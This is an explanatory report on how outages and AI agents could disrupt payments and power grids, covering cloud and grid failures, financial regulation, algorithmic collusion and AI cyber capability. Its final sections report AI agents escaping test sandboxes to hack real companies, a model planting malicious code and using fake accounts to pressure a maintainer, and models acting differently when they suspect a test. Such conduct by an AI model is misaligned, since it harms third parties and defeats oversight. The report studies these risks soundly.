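Rogers, one of Canada's three big telecoms companies, lost its entire network early on Friday 8 July 2022. Staff upgrading the core of the network had removed a filter, and the resulting flood of routing data overwhelmed the equipment that directs traffic. More than 12 million customers lost mobile, home phone or internet service, most for about a day.

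Interac, which runs Canada's debit card network, depended on Rogers for its connections. When Rogers's network failed, debit purchases and Interac transfers stopped across the country, even for shoppers and shops that used other phone companies. Credit cards still worked wherever the shop had another internet provider. Interac said afterwards that it would add a supplier.

The outage also made repairs harder, because Rogers' engineers relied on the failed network to reach equipment and one another. Canada's power supply ran normally, but a similar phone outage just after a storm would be more serious for a power company, because its crews and customers would struggle to report fallen lines. Canadian telecoms companies have since agreed to carry one another's customers in an emergency.

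### One update on millions of computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software, which monitors Windows computers for intruders. The computers crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled 8.5 million machines. Staff had to repair many of them one at a time, and about 3% were still offline six days later.

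Those machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but large organisations are the main buyers of this kind of software, so the crashes hit airlines, hospitals and banks. In Australia, supermarket tills stopped and some bank customers had trouble with transfers. The effect on payments varied with the security software each bank or shop used. The main card networks and settlement systems kept working. Office computers crashed at some power companies, but the grid ran normally.

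A second data centre gives little protection against a faulty software update if its computers receive the update at the same moment. Firms can reduce the risk by installing updates on a few machines first. Control rooms commonly test software before installing it, which makes them slower to fix security holes but less likely to fail all at once.

### Two cloud outages, a year apart

Cloud companies rent out computing from groups of data centres called regions. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's oldest region, in Virginia, disrupted thousands of services for about 15 hours. Two automated processes had interfered with each other and erased the address other programs used to find an important database. Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but other services in the region that the failure had disrupted took about 12 more hours to recover.

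The payment app Venmo was among the services that failed in the United States, and Lloyds and Halifax customers in Britain had trouble with banking apps. The power grid was unaffected. A company can keep its own data in Europe and still be affected by a fault in the United States if it uses a service that relies on data centres in Virginia.

A year later, on 20 October 2026, a Google Cloud outage hit British banks. In its incident report, Google Cloud (2026) traced the outage to a fault in an underground electricity cable outside one of its London-region data centres. The backup generators did not start, and the computers stopped when the batteries ran out at about 7 a.m.

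Mains power returned to the computer halls after about 80 minutes, but the disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes. Storage equipment had shut down without warning, so engineers had to check that it had lost no data before letting customers back in. Meanwhile, the failed site's work moved to neighbouring sites in the region and overloaded them. Customers who had paid for a backup in another part of the region sometimes found it had no room.

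The digital bank Revolut listed card payments and cash withdrawals among the affected services, according to KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*. *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026) also lists Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC and Lloyds among the banks whose customers reported problems. Such reports don't always show the cause. ING in Germany had problems with its website and app on the same day but said it saw no sign of a connection to an outside supplier.

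The London outage began with a very small fault in the power supply. One damaged cable interrupted card payments for customers who probably still had electricity at home. The failure spread from power to payments through a cloud company, and it reached several banks because they all used that company.

### Satellite time

Navigation satellites such as GPS also broadcast very accurate time. Mobile networks use it to synchronise their masts, trading firms to record the order of deals, and grid operators to compare measurements taken hundreds of kilometres apart.

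The best-known fault occurred on 26 January 2016, when the US Air Force retired an old GPS satellite and others began broadcasting a time correction that was wrong by about 13 millionths of a second. Telecoms equipment in several countries raised alarms for around 12 hours, but payments and power supplies continued. The episode is weak evidence about a longer or larger failure, because the error was tiny and many sites have their own precise clocks that can keep time for hours or days without a satellite.

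### Rules for suppliers that many banks share

A bank can move to a second cloud company, but it cannot tell how many other banks plan to move to the same one. Financial supervisors have therefore begun to oversee the largest suppliers directly.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, payment firms and clearing houses to keep a register of their technology contracts, report serious incidents, test their systems and plan how they would leave an important supplier. Supervisors can use the registers to see which companies large parts of the industry depend on. In 2025, EU regulators used them to designate 19 critical providers, including Google Cloud, telecoms companies such as Orange and Deutsche Telekom, and data-centre operators.

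Supervisors can inspect these providers and recommend changes. If a provider refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. If it ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. That would itself disrupt payments, so this power is probably more useful as a threat.

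Britain has a similar regime for suppliers it calls critical third parties. The Treasury decides which suppliers to include, and the Bank of England and the financial regulators supervise the services those suppliers provide to the financial sector. Suppliers must report serious incidents and regularly test whether they could keep those services running. Google Cloud, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle came under this oversight in July 2026, KSL reported. The London outage happened three months later, which is too soon to tell whether oversight makes such failures rarer or shorter.

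Under both regimes, banks remain responsible for their own services. Neither regime limits how many banks may use one cloud company, so the rules can make a shared supplier more reliable without making the industry less dependent on it. A strict limit would have drawbacks, since a small bank's own data centre may well fail more often than a large cloud company's.

Both regimes exist to protect the financial system. The EU's NIS2 directive, a wider cybersecurity law, covers energy, banking, telecoms and cloud companies and requires them to manage risks from their suppliers. National cybersecurity authorities generally enforce it, so a financial supervisor examining a cloud company has no particular duty to consider how a failure would affect power companies that use the same service.

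### Data centres that leave the grid together

Data centres also affect the grid as customers. The largest draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city, and the growth of AI is adding more of them. They hold the computers of banks, card processors and AI companies, so their owners work hard to prevent interruptions. When the voltage dips, batteries take over within a fraction of a second, and generators start if the problem lasts.

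One data centre disconnecting from the grid in this way does little harm, but where many stand close together, the same disturbance can make them all disconnect at once. The sudden surplus of power raises the grid's frequency, and voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a piece of protective equipment failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. The line's own protection worked as intended, but data centres switched themselves to backup power, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid, according to *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which writes the reliability standards for the North American grid. About 1,260 megawatts of that demand stayed off the grid for hours, partly because staff had to reconnect some sites by hand.

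The effect on the grid was mild. Frequency rose from 60 hertz to 60.047 and settled after about four minutes, and operators brought the voltage back to its normal range. NERC was worried because nobody had expected the loss of demand. Grid operators have long planned for a large power station to fail without warning, but not for demand to drop suddenly by so much.

A loss of about the same size followed in February 2025. Then, on 22 July 2026, a fault on another Virginian line led to a loss of about 3,800 megawatts of demand, the largest that PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., has experienced. Demand across its area fell from 99,984 megawatts to 96,205. The first data centres to disconnect had been drawing 2,970 megawatts. Their loss pushed up the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing another 1,099 megawatts, to disconnect.

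PJM cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, while NERC's standards allow 30. It reported no significant effect on reliability, despite large swings in voltage and frequency. The operator's response remained adequate, but the losses more than doubled in two years, so the trend is more worrying than any single event. Power Magazine attributes the pattern partly to companies reusing designs across sites, which makes many sites react in the same way. It also reports that the number of such losses in Texas has risen since 2023.

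None of these events is known to have disrupted payments. The data centres kept running on their own power, so a bank using them probably noticed nothing. But a disturbance that sends dozens of sites to backup power together tests all their batteries and generators at once, and the London outage shows that such equipment sometimes fails. On 15 July 2026, a voltage drop lasting three thousandths of a second led to almost 15 hours of disruption for some specialist services in the Netherlands, according to a separate incident report from Google Cloud (2026). An owner who has seen this happen has good reason to disconnect from the grid early, which mostly causes problems for the grid rather than the data centre.

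### From advice to mandatory standards

NERC first suggested, in its January 2025 review of the 2024 event, that grid companies ask data centres for models of how their equipment behaves, study how much demand one fault could remove, and agree how fast sites may reconnect. Reconnection needs to be controlled because 1,500 megawatts of demand returning at once would leave the grid short of power.

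Formal recommendations followed in September 2025. The replies convinced NERC that immediate action was needed, according to its paper on the next step (NERC, 2026). Grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for dealing with computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) adds that some sites cause large swings in power, which can develop within seconds and leave operators almost no time to react.

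NERC therefore issued its strongest type of alert on 4 May 2026. *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) sets out seven "essential actions" for grid companies, including collecting better data from each site, testing its equipment before it enters service, installing recorders to capture disturbances, and setting up direct communication between control rooms and data centres. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for failing to act on the alert. It sent the alert to grid companies because data centres were not subject to its standards.

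*Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued on 16 July by FERC, the US federal energy regulator, requires NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for computing loads by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. The record loss in Virginia came six days after the order.

The draft standards passed NERC's final ballot in October and would cover sites of 50 megawatts or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In May, NERC was considering registration criteria that started at 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts. A higher threshold spares smaller sites the paperwork, but dozens of them in one area could still add up to a large loss. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal regulator in November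 (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

The first standards will not require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, although that change would do most to prevent a repeat of the Virginian events. PJM expects NERC to add the requirement in 2027. Wind and solar farms also used to disconnect too readily during minor faults, and PJM and its members adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. PJM's head of system operations wants the rules for data centres in place before new sites connect. Sites that open before then may need new settings or equipment to comply.

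## What an AI agent with financial access could disrupt

Most of the outages described so far began when something failed, but an AI agent with permission to trade or pay could cause losses while every system works correctly. Exchanges, clearing houses and card networks would carry out its instructions like anyone else's. The losses would spread to other companies mainly through prices and unpaid debts. Backup equipment does not prevent such losses, so the main protections are limits on what the agent may buy, owe or spend.

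### What agents may do with money in 2026

Software already does most of the trading on some European power exchanges. On EPEX, one of the largest, automated systems' share of trading volume rose from 44% in 2020 to 70% in 2024, according to the *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) from ACER, the EU agency that coordinates national energy regulators. REMIT, the EU law against insider trading and market manipulation in wholesale energy, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a program decides matters such as the price, size or timing of an order with little or no human involvement. That includes simple programs with fixed rules as well as AI agents, and the EPEX figures do not separate the two.

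Regulators have incomplete information about which traders use trading algorithms. The law requires traders to declare their use, but only 671 of the 21,169 on the EU register have done so, far fewer than ACER's analysts would expect from what they see in the markets. In October 2027, ACER will start receiving a code that identifies the algorithm behind each trade.

Agents that shop and pay bills handle much less money. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that research cited by Mastercard in July 2026 put their share of global online purchases at 0.4% by number and 0.2% by value. If every shopping agent had failed at once, online shops would have lost about one sale in 250. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in live use in October and expected to double that within months, but its chief executive called the volume "very small". Visa expects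 automatic payment of invoices between businesses to be among the first uses to catch on. An agent that pays invoices also decides when cash leaves a company's account, so it takes over part of the treasurer's job.

Technology firms are joining these schemes quickly. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported two such deals in November. Forecasts of the market's value in 2030 range from $5 trillion to a tiny fraction of that, so they are of little use for judging the risk.

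### Mistakes

An agent could cause harm by making a mistake or by pursuing its goal in a way its owner did not intend, and a person could use it to cheat. Expensive mistakes have already happened in power markets without AI agents. In November 2023, Kinect Energy Sweden mistakenly submitted a sell order that drove the day-ahead price in Finland to −€500 per MWh for ten hours, according to ACER's *National regulatory authorities’ activities related to suspicious transactions and order reports* (2026). At a negative price, sellers pay buyers to take the power. A 100-megawatt wind farm that had offered its output at any price would have owed €500,000 for those ten hours at full output.

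The −€500 floor on European day-ahead prices stopped the fall but did not correct the error. A price that low encourages power stations to stop and customers to use more, which could strain a grid in winter. Companies could still correct their plans in the intraday market, and Finland had no power cuts. The Finnish regulator treated the order as negligent market manipulation and in December 2025 asked a court to fine the company. An agent's owner could therefore face a manipulation case over an unintended order.

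Software can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended stock orders and lost the firm about $460 million in 45 minutes. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight needed a rescue within days.

### Manipulation and its penalties

Regulators have long punished banks and energy companies for manipulating energy markets. U.S. regulators have imposed the largest penalties. In the cases below, FERC settled with both banks, and neither admitted a violation.

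| Company | Market | Regulator's country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's energy trading arm | Electricity | United States | Paid $410 million in 2013 |
| Barclays | Electricity | United States | Faced an order for about $470 million in 2013; settled for $105 million in 2017 |
| Neuro Energia y Gestion, Gesternova, Axpo Iberia | Electricity | Spain | Sanctioned in 2024 for manipulation with trading bots; could appeal |
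| Danske Commodities | Gas pipeline capacity | France | €8 million fine in 2025, under appeal |
| Equinor | Gas pipeline capacity | France | €4 million fine in 2025, under appeal |
| Enet Energy | Gas | Spain | €1 million fine in 2025, cut by 40% for admitting responsibility and paying early |
| Energi Danmark | Electricity transmission capacity | Denmark | Fine of about €51,000 in 2025 |

The Spanish bot cases show that regulators can apply existing rules to automated trading. But people ran those bots for their own benefit, so the cases offer little guidance on how a court would treat an agent that found a manipulative strategy by itself.

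Fines may also come too late to stop a fast-moving agent. National regulators issued eight REMIT decisions in 2025, with fines totalling €13.06 million. Reports of suspicious trading from exchanges and brokers doubled that year to 204, and 78% of the resulting cases were still in initial review at the end of January 2026. Nine national authorities said limited staff or computer systems were a problem.

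### One trader's default at Nasdaq Clearing

A trader can also cause heavy losses without breaking any market rules, by being unable to pay. *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, describes how Einar Aas, a Norwegian trading for himself, used futures to bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. Weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy pushed them apart. On 10 September 2018, Aas could not fully pay a margin call from Nasdaq Clearing, the Swedish clearing house, which declared him in default the next morning.

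The loss exceeded Aas's collateral by €114 million. The clearing house first used €7 million of its own capital, then took the other €107 million from a €166 million fund that its other members had paid into. It did not need its further reserves.

The collateral was too small for such a concentrated bet. Nasdaq had halved part of the margin because it assumed that Nordic and German prices would keep moving together. It also charged nothing extra for the size of the position, although Aas held a large part of a shrinking market. When the American bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, a London clearing house closed the bank's $9 trillion portfolio of interest-rate contracts using only about a third of the margin. That portfolio was far larger than Aas's, but it was more balanced and the clearing house could sell it in a bigger market.

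*Warning and administrative fine* (2021), by Sweden's financial regulator Finansinspektionen, describes other weaknesses. Aas was the only member who was a private individual, and Nasdaq Clearing checked its members' finances just once a year, using their latest annual accounts. The regulator fined it 300 million kronor for these checks, for a separate error that had made some margin calls too small, and for keeping the contracts from the default until June 2019. The other members, including municipalities and municipally owned companies, had to refill the fund. Nasdaq paid them back about €20 million, and their final losses were between 250 and 350 million kronor.

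An agent could build a position like that one, perhaps faster, and limiting its deposits would not be enough to prevent this. If initial margin is 10%, a €1 million deposit supports €10 million of contracts, and a 30% price move against the position then costs €3 million. The agent's owner therefore also needs to limit the size of the position, and the clearing house needs to know whether the owner can pay. The Nasdaq default did not affect the power supply.

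### Raising prices together without an agreement

Companies that agree to keep prices high break competition law. But prices can also stay high without an agreement if each company's trading program separately learns that undercutting the others is unprofitable. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tested whether this could happen in a power market. They simulated a small grid with four generators, where a learning program set each generator's bids to maximize its long-run profit. After each round, a program received its own output and profit and the prices across the grid. It did not receive its rivals' bids and could not communicate with them when bidding. They ran 18 versions of the market for 100,000 rounds each, varying demand, the cost differences between generators, and whether the power lines had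 limited capacity.

When the transmission lines had ample capacity, prices were mostly only modestly above the competitive level, the price that would result if every generator bid its true cost. Prices were much higher when capacity was limited. High prices alone do not prove collusion, however, because a generator can charge more on its own when full lines prevent others from replacing it.

The engineers examined three suspicious versions more closely. They forced one generator to maximize its immediate profit and watched how the others responded. In the two versions with low demand, rivals cut their bids, which reduced that generator's profit, and later raised them again. In the third, with higher demand, the rivals hardly reacted and the generator kept its gain, so the high prices there probably came from ordinary market power.

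A second test removed nearly all of the programs' memory and made them give little weight to future profits. The retaliation disappeared, as expected if the programs had been colluding, but bids did not consistently fall. So congested lines explain part of the high prices even in the low-demand versions. In a third test, the generators took turns choosing the response that was most profitable immediately. In the low-demand versions, their profits rose at first, then generally fell below their earlier level.

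Two of the three versions were therefore consistent with tacit collusion, but the engineers had picked the most suspicious cases, so the result can't be used to estimate how common it would be. Demand and costs also never changed within a version, which makes a stable pattern easier to learn. During training, the component that scored each program's choices could use information about the whole market, which rival companies would not normally share. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about programs that competitors train separately.

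Language models can behave similarly. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which simulated firms run by language models divided markets among themselves without communicating directly.

#### Evidence from Australian batteries

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studies large batteries in eastern Australia's electricity market in 2025 and 2026. Their owners mostly leave bidding to software from outside suppliers. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, control two-thirds of the battery capacity whose supplier is known.

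Eschenbaum recalculated market results as if a battery had sold power that it had actually held back. In the evening peak, batteries held back power that they could have sold at a profit when selling it would have reduced the profits of batteries with the same software but different owners. The estimated weight that a battery's bids gave to those other batteries' profits was close to 1, on a scale from 0 (no weight) to 1 (the same weight as its own owner's profit).

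The effect appeared only where one supplier's software controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity on offer near the market price. To test whether this was a coincidence, Eschenbaum formed 500 comparison groups from batteries with different software, and none explained the bids as well as the real group. The effect was strongest in bids from the last 15 minutes before delivery, when price forecasts are accurate, so forecasting errors are an unlikely explanation.

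The estimated cost to consumers is about A$5.5 million a year. That is small compared with the nearly A$200 million in compensation and emergency reserves from Australia's 2022 market suspension, but it would grow as companies build more batteries. Competition authorities that look only at who owns the batteries would miss the effect. The bids do not show whether it comes from the software's design or from something the software learned, which would matter for deciding who is responsible.

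More public information has mixed effects. In July 2025, Australia began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held. Batteries then responded better to shortages, but those with the same software also bid more alike.

### Could agents empty a bank or a market?

People can already withdraw money very quickly with their phones, though no bank run is known to have started with AI agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed it.

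Agents might also move money for ordinary reasons, such as a better interest rate elsewhere. Suppose a bank has €50 billion of deposits and €10 billion ready to pay out. If agents manage 5% of the deposits and withdraw them all at once, the bank can pay the €2.5 billion from the money it has ready. If they manage 30%, they ask for €15 billion, and the bank must borrow or sell securities the same day. Deposit insurance calms people who are worried about losing their money, so it would not stop agents that were only looking for a higher rate.

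Whether many agents would move deposits at the same time depends partly on how many use the same model and react to the same news. The Australian batteries are the best available evidence that shared software can make competitors act alike, though that case involved power sales, not deposits.

The payment system would also limit how much money could leave on a Saturday night. In the euro area, banks set money aside for instant payments, and a payment fails if the bank's balance is too low. But customers might see the failed payments as a sign of trouble and withdraw more on Monday.

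Automated traders can disrupt a market by withdrawing from it. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes as many of them stopped buying, and most of the fall reversed within about half an hour. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier, but let trades at less extreme prices stand.

#### What the financial authorities have published

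The Bank of England does not think financial firms yet use generative or agentic AI in a way that threatens the whole financial system, but it expects the risks to increase, perhaps rapidly. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for such threats, asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported in April that the Bank had begun testing these risks.

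On 10 June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, proposed 12 practices for the responsible use of AI (TechInformed, 2026), which it has since finalised. They cover how firms govern AI, manage it from development to retirement, protect it from cyber attacks and oversee outside suppliers. The practices are advice to firms and do not limit how much money agents may control. *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (The Standard, 2026) reported that financial firms mostly use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. Regulators therefore still have some time before agents control large sums.

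### What would limit the damage

Each limit works best against a particular kind of harm, and most have a known weakness.

| Harm | Main limit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken order | Maximum order size and price limits | A wrong price can last until the next auction |
| A trader losing more than it can pay | Margin and position limits | Margin may be too low for a concentrated position |
| A burst of faulty trades | The exchange's right to cancel them | Usually covers only extreme prices |
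| An agent overspending | Payment caps and cancellable card details | Many agents may fail together |
| A harmful but permitted transaction | Human approval | People cannot check millions of transactions |
| Manipulation on an owner's orders | Fines and trading bans | Cases take years |
| Tacit collusion | Caps on market prices | Prices can stay high below the cap |

REMIT now requires some of these protections for algorithmic traders. They must set thresholds that stop erroneous orders, test and monitor their software, and plan for its failure. Some exchanges also limit how many orders a trader may send for each completed trade. Such rules suit fast programs because the limits act before an order reaches the market.

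Payment caps also work without anyone watching. Mastercard wants shopping agents to use a token in place of the customer's chosen card number, which a bank can cancel without replacing the card, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). Mastercard also expects shoppers to grant agents authority gradually, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026). A cap protects each customer better than it protects the bank. If a million customers let agents spend up to €200 a day, an error shared by all the agents could cost €200 million in a day.

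Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that expecting a person to approve every action an AI agent takes was probably unrealistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. European wholesale energy markets now record more than 30 million transactions a day, and spending ten seconds on each would take over 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The FSB's proposals also took account of the limits of human review, and The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a move towards automated supervision. But if the monitor and the agent rely on the same model, they may miss the same mistake. Human approval is still useful for the few large or unusual transactions, such as a transfer above €1 million or a position above a set size.

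None of these harms would normally cut off electricity, since grid operators dispatch power plants without waiting for payment. An agent could still affect supply by withholding a power station's or battery's output from the market. On most days another plant replaces it at a higher price. During a shortage, the grid operator may have to order plants to be available, as Australia's did in June 2022. If many of the withheld plants used the same software, the operator's staff might have to issue dozens of these orders within minutes.

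## What an AI agent with operational access could disrupt

Caps on trades and spending do little to restrain an agent with operational access, because it can change the systems themselves. One bad change to widely shared software can stop payments across a country. People and simple automated programs have already done this by accident. Cutting off electricity for more than a few hours is harder, because a grid has many separate sites, equipment that protects itself, and staff who can operate switches by hand. AI models became far better at breaking into computer networks in 2026, but the strongest results come from simulations in which no security staff defended the network.

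### Advice and the power to act

Most utilities use AI to inform their staff, who then decide what to do. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* describes companies that use AI to forecast demand and weather and to manage trees near power lines. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI to spot equipment problems before they affect customers. If one of these programs makes a mistake, a crew may waste a trip or miss a fault, but the grid keeps running.

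Other software acts without human approval. Much of it follows fixed rules and involves no AI, such as the software that automatically activates reserves to correct the grid's frequency.

| Task | What the software does | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Predicts how much power customers will use | Staff who plan generation |
| Inspecting lines | Picks out likely faults in images | Repair crews |
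| Dispatch | Calculates which plants should run, usually by conventional methods | Control-room staff, or the software under their supervision |
| Running a grid battery | Sets the prices that decide when it charges and discharges | Often the software |
| Cutting demand at busy times | Chooses which customers' equipment to turn down | Often the software, under contracts the customers signed |
| Checking card purchases for fraud | Estimates the risk of each purchase | Often the software, which can refuse it |

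Regulators do not yet know how much of this work AI does. On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator gave electricity, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. It was worried about a "growing dependency" on systems that can produce false answers, suffer cyber attacks or fail because of setup errors.

Banks have the same difficulty, according to *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), issued by the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. The warning notes that a bank may have AI in its customer services, its internal agents and its suppliers' products, which makes the AI hard to track. A bank that has lost track of its agents cannot be sure what they can change.

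In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its counterparts in other countries issued non-binding guidance advising organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Agencies Worldwide Warn About Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reported their concern that every component of an agent gives attackers another way in.

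Saman Zonouz, who studies grid security at Georgia Tech, expects that some AI systems may become able to change how the grid operates. His laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can trick AI systems. An engineer may catch bad advice from an AI before following it, but an AI with operational access may act on its mistake immediately. According to Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), Zonouz wants a grid that keeps operating safely even if its AI fails or is taken over by an attacker.

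### Authorised changes that go wrong

An agent whose owner has given it access could disrupt payments without breaking in. Many of the worst payment outages began with authorized changes, such as the mistimed automated maintenance that stopped Fedwire and the upgrade that took down Rogers' network.

An agent that maintains software could make the same kinds of mistakes as human engineers, but more often, because it makes more changes. If a bank's engineers make 50 changes a day and one change in 100,000 causes a serious outage, the bank can expect one such outage about every five and a half years. If agents make 5,000 changes a day with the same error rate, the bank can expect one every 20 days. The agents' error rate would have to be 100 times lower to keep outages as rare as before.

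An AI agent might make changes more reliably than a tired engineer, since it can test them more thoroughly. But the bank can limit the damage from a bad change without relying on the agent's judgement. It can apply each change to a few machines first, keep the old version ready to restore, and let people stop the agent at any time.

AI is also increasing the number of urgent software updates. Models now find software flaws quickly, and the ESRB expects them to find many more. It warned that a model can now turn a flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, which once took experts days or weeks. A large number of urgent updates would force banks to choose between leaving flaws open and installing updates with less testing. Installing them with less testing can stop payments, as a software update to T2 did in the summer of 2026.

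Power companies often cannot test or upgrade their industrial systems quickly, because doing so can interrupt service and many operators are short of staff and money. *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises such companies, therefore recommends concentrating on keeping control systems off the public internet.

### How well AI models break into networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks to test whether AI models can attack them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected one, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both succeeded in every run they completed, although AISI had not planted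 a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Despite its name, Zero Energy is a simulated commercial research company with no connection to electricity.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. A model with a 78% success rate would do this in only about one in 20 sets of 12 runs, so the true rate under the test conditions is probably higher. The median run took 15.4 hours, rather than five, and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

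The test conditions helped the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such tasks. The network had automated security software, but no security staff or AI system was responding to alarms. It was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most companies rely on. AISI also turned off one protection that did not work well in the simulation, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

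The absence of defenders probably matters most, since a good security team could notice an intruder during 15 hours of activity. But Zorz notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results. The task was to take control of one part of a network, so the test did not show whether a model could keep a service down afterwards.

There is less evidence about industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI has acknowledged that its simulations lacked active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms.

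In October 2026 the security company Frenos published tests of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts. Three that Frenos counted among the most advanced succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%, and the best foreign open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, succeeded in 36.2%. Frenos did not name the models, and the reason for the gap is unclear. Some models may have refused the task, or the simple setup may have suited them badly.

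Frenos tested only planning. The researchers supplied information about possible targets, so the models did not have to break into anything. A plan that looks right may also fail at a real site. But Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack could interrupt a service.

Safeguards will restrain attackers less if downloadable (open-weight) models catch up with the leading ones, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they run on their own computers. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind, and it later measured a smaller gap. It cautioned that open-weight models may not match the most recent advances as quickly.

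### Agents that attacked real systems during tests

Several AI agents broke into real companies' systems during testing in 2026. *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents over the following weeks, according to *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

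Anthropic examined four incidents involving its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned (contrary to the developer's intentions) but found no attempt to conceal it.

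In a separate, more troubling incident at AISI in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. AISI reported no harm, but Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI later replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the number of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work. In another set of AISI simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

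All these agents were taking part in security tests, whereas a maintenance agent at a bank would have no instruction to attack anything. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would exceed their permissions, but much stronger evidence that telling an agent where its task ends is not enough. Giving the agent no network connection is a better limit, but in Anthropic's four cases the testers wrongly believed the agents had none.

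### Attacks on power grids by people

Human attackers have interrupted power supplies through computer networks, but so far only briefly.

| Attack | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | One to six hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | The city lost about a fifth of its electricity supply | A little over an hour |
| Poland, December 2025 | Operators lost contact with about 30 wind and solar farms, and attackers also hit a large heating plant | No loss of electricity or heat |

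The recovery times in the table understate the disruption to the companies. In March 2016, more than two months after the attack, Wired reported that the Ukrainian control centres were still not fully working and that staff were operating equipment by hand. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, found that the attackers had damaged equipment, although the wind and solar farms kept producing power.

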